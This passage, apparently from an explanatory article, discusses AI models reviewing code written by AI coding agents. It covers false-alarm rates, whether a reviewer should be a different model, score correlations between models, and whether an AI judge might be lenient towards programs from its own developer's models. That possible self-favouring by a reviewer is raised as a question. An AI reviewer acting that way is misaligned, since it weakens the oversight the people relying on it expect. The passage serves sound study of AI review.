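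In the same process, several reviewers with different specialities examine the finished code, and a final judge can turn a pass into a failure but not the other way round. This rule protects against a persuasive defence of bad code, but it preserves false alarms unless the reviewers withdraw them first. If each of five reviewers independently objects to 10% of correct changes, about 41% of correct changes will draw at least one false objection (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

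### Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

A reviewer can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the coding agent. The coder and tester in the ChatGPT team used the same model, and the pair did better than the coder alone in all four columns of the table. But those benchmarks mostly test behaviour that the task describes, so they don't show whether the tester would notice something the coder had never considered.

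Switching to another model sometimes changes the scores little more than running the same model again. Lee and colleagues compared source inspections by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, working from the same contracts. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.72, compared with 0.74 between two runs of Sol. Models from different companies might differ more, especially without a contract specifying what to check.

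The false-alarm study found much larger differences between models from different companies. With the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected 89.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 33.0%. A team that replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would see far fewer false alarms, but it would also need to know how many real faults each model catches.

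A reviewer might also be lenient towards programs written by its own developer's models. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* shows no obvious sign of this, as two Anthropic models came first and second with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. But the benchmark wasn't designed to test for such a bias.

None of these experiments compares the model that wrote a program with a different model at finding the same unwritten constraint. A fair comparison would need games that lack a boundary rule and games that have one, including some where the rule is a single setting far from the code that moves the ship. Suppose there are 50 of each. The coding agent's own model might report a missing boundary in 30 of the faulty games and 5 of the sound ones, while a different model might report one in 40 and 25. The second reviewer would catch ten more omissions but raise 20 more false alarms. If each report includes the keys to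 press to reproduce the problem, as in the review of the ship game, the coding agent can dismiss most of those 20 by running the game, and the second reviewer is probably the better choice. The first is safer if the coding agent changes the program after every report without checking it.
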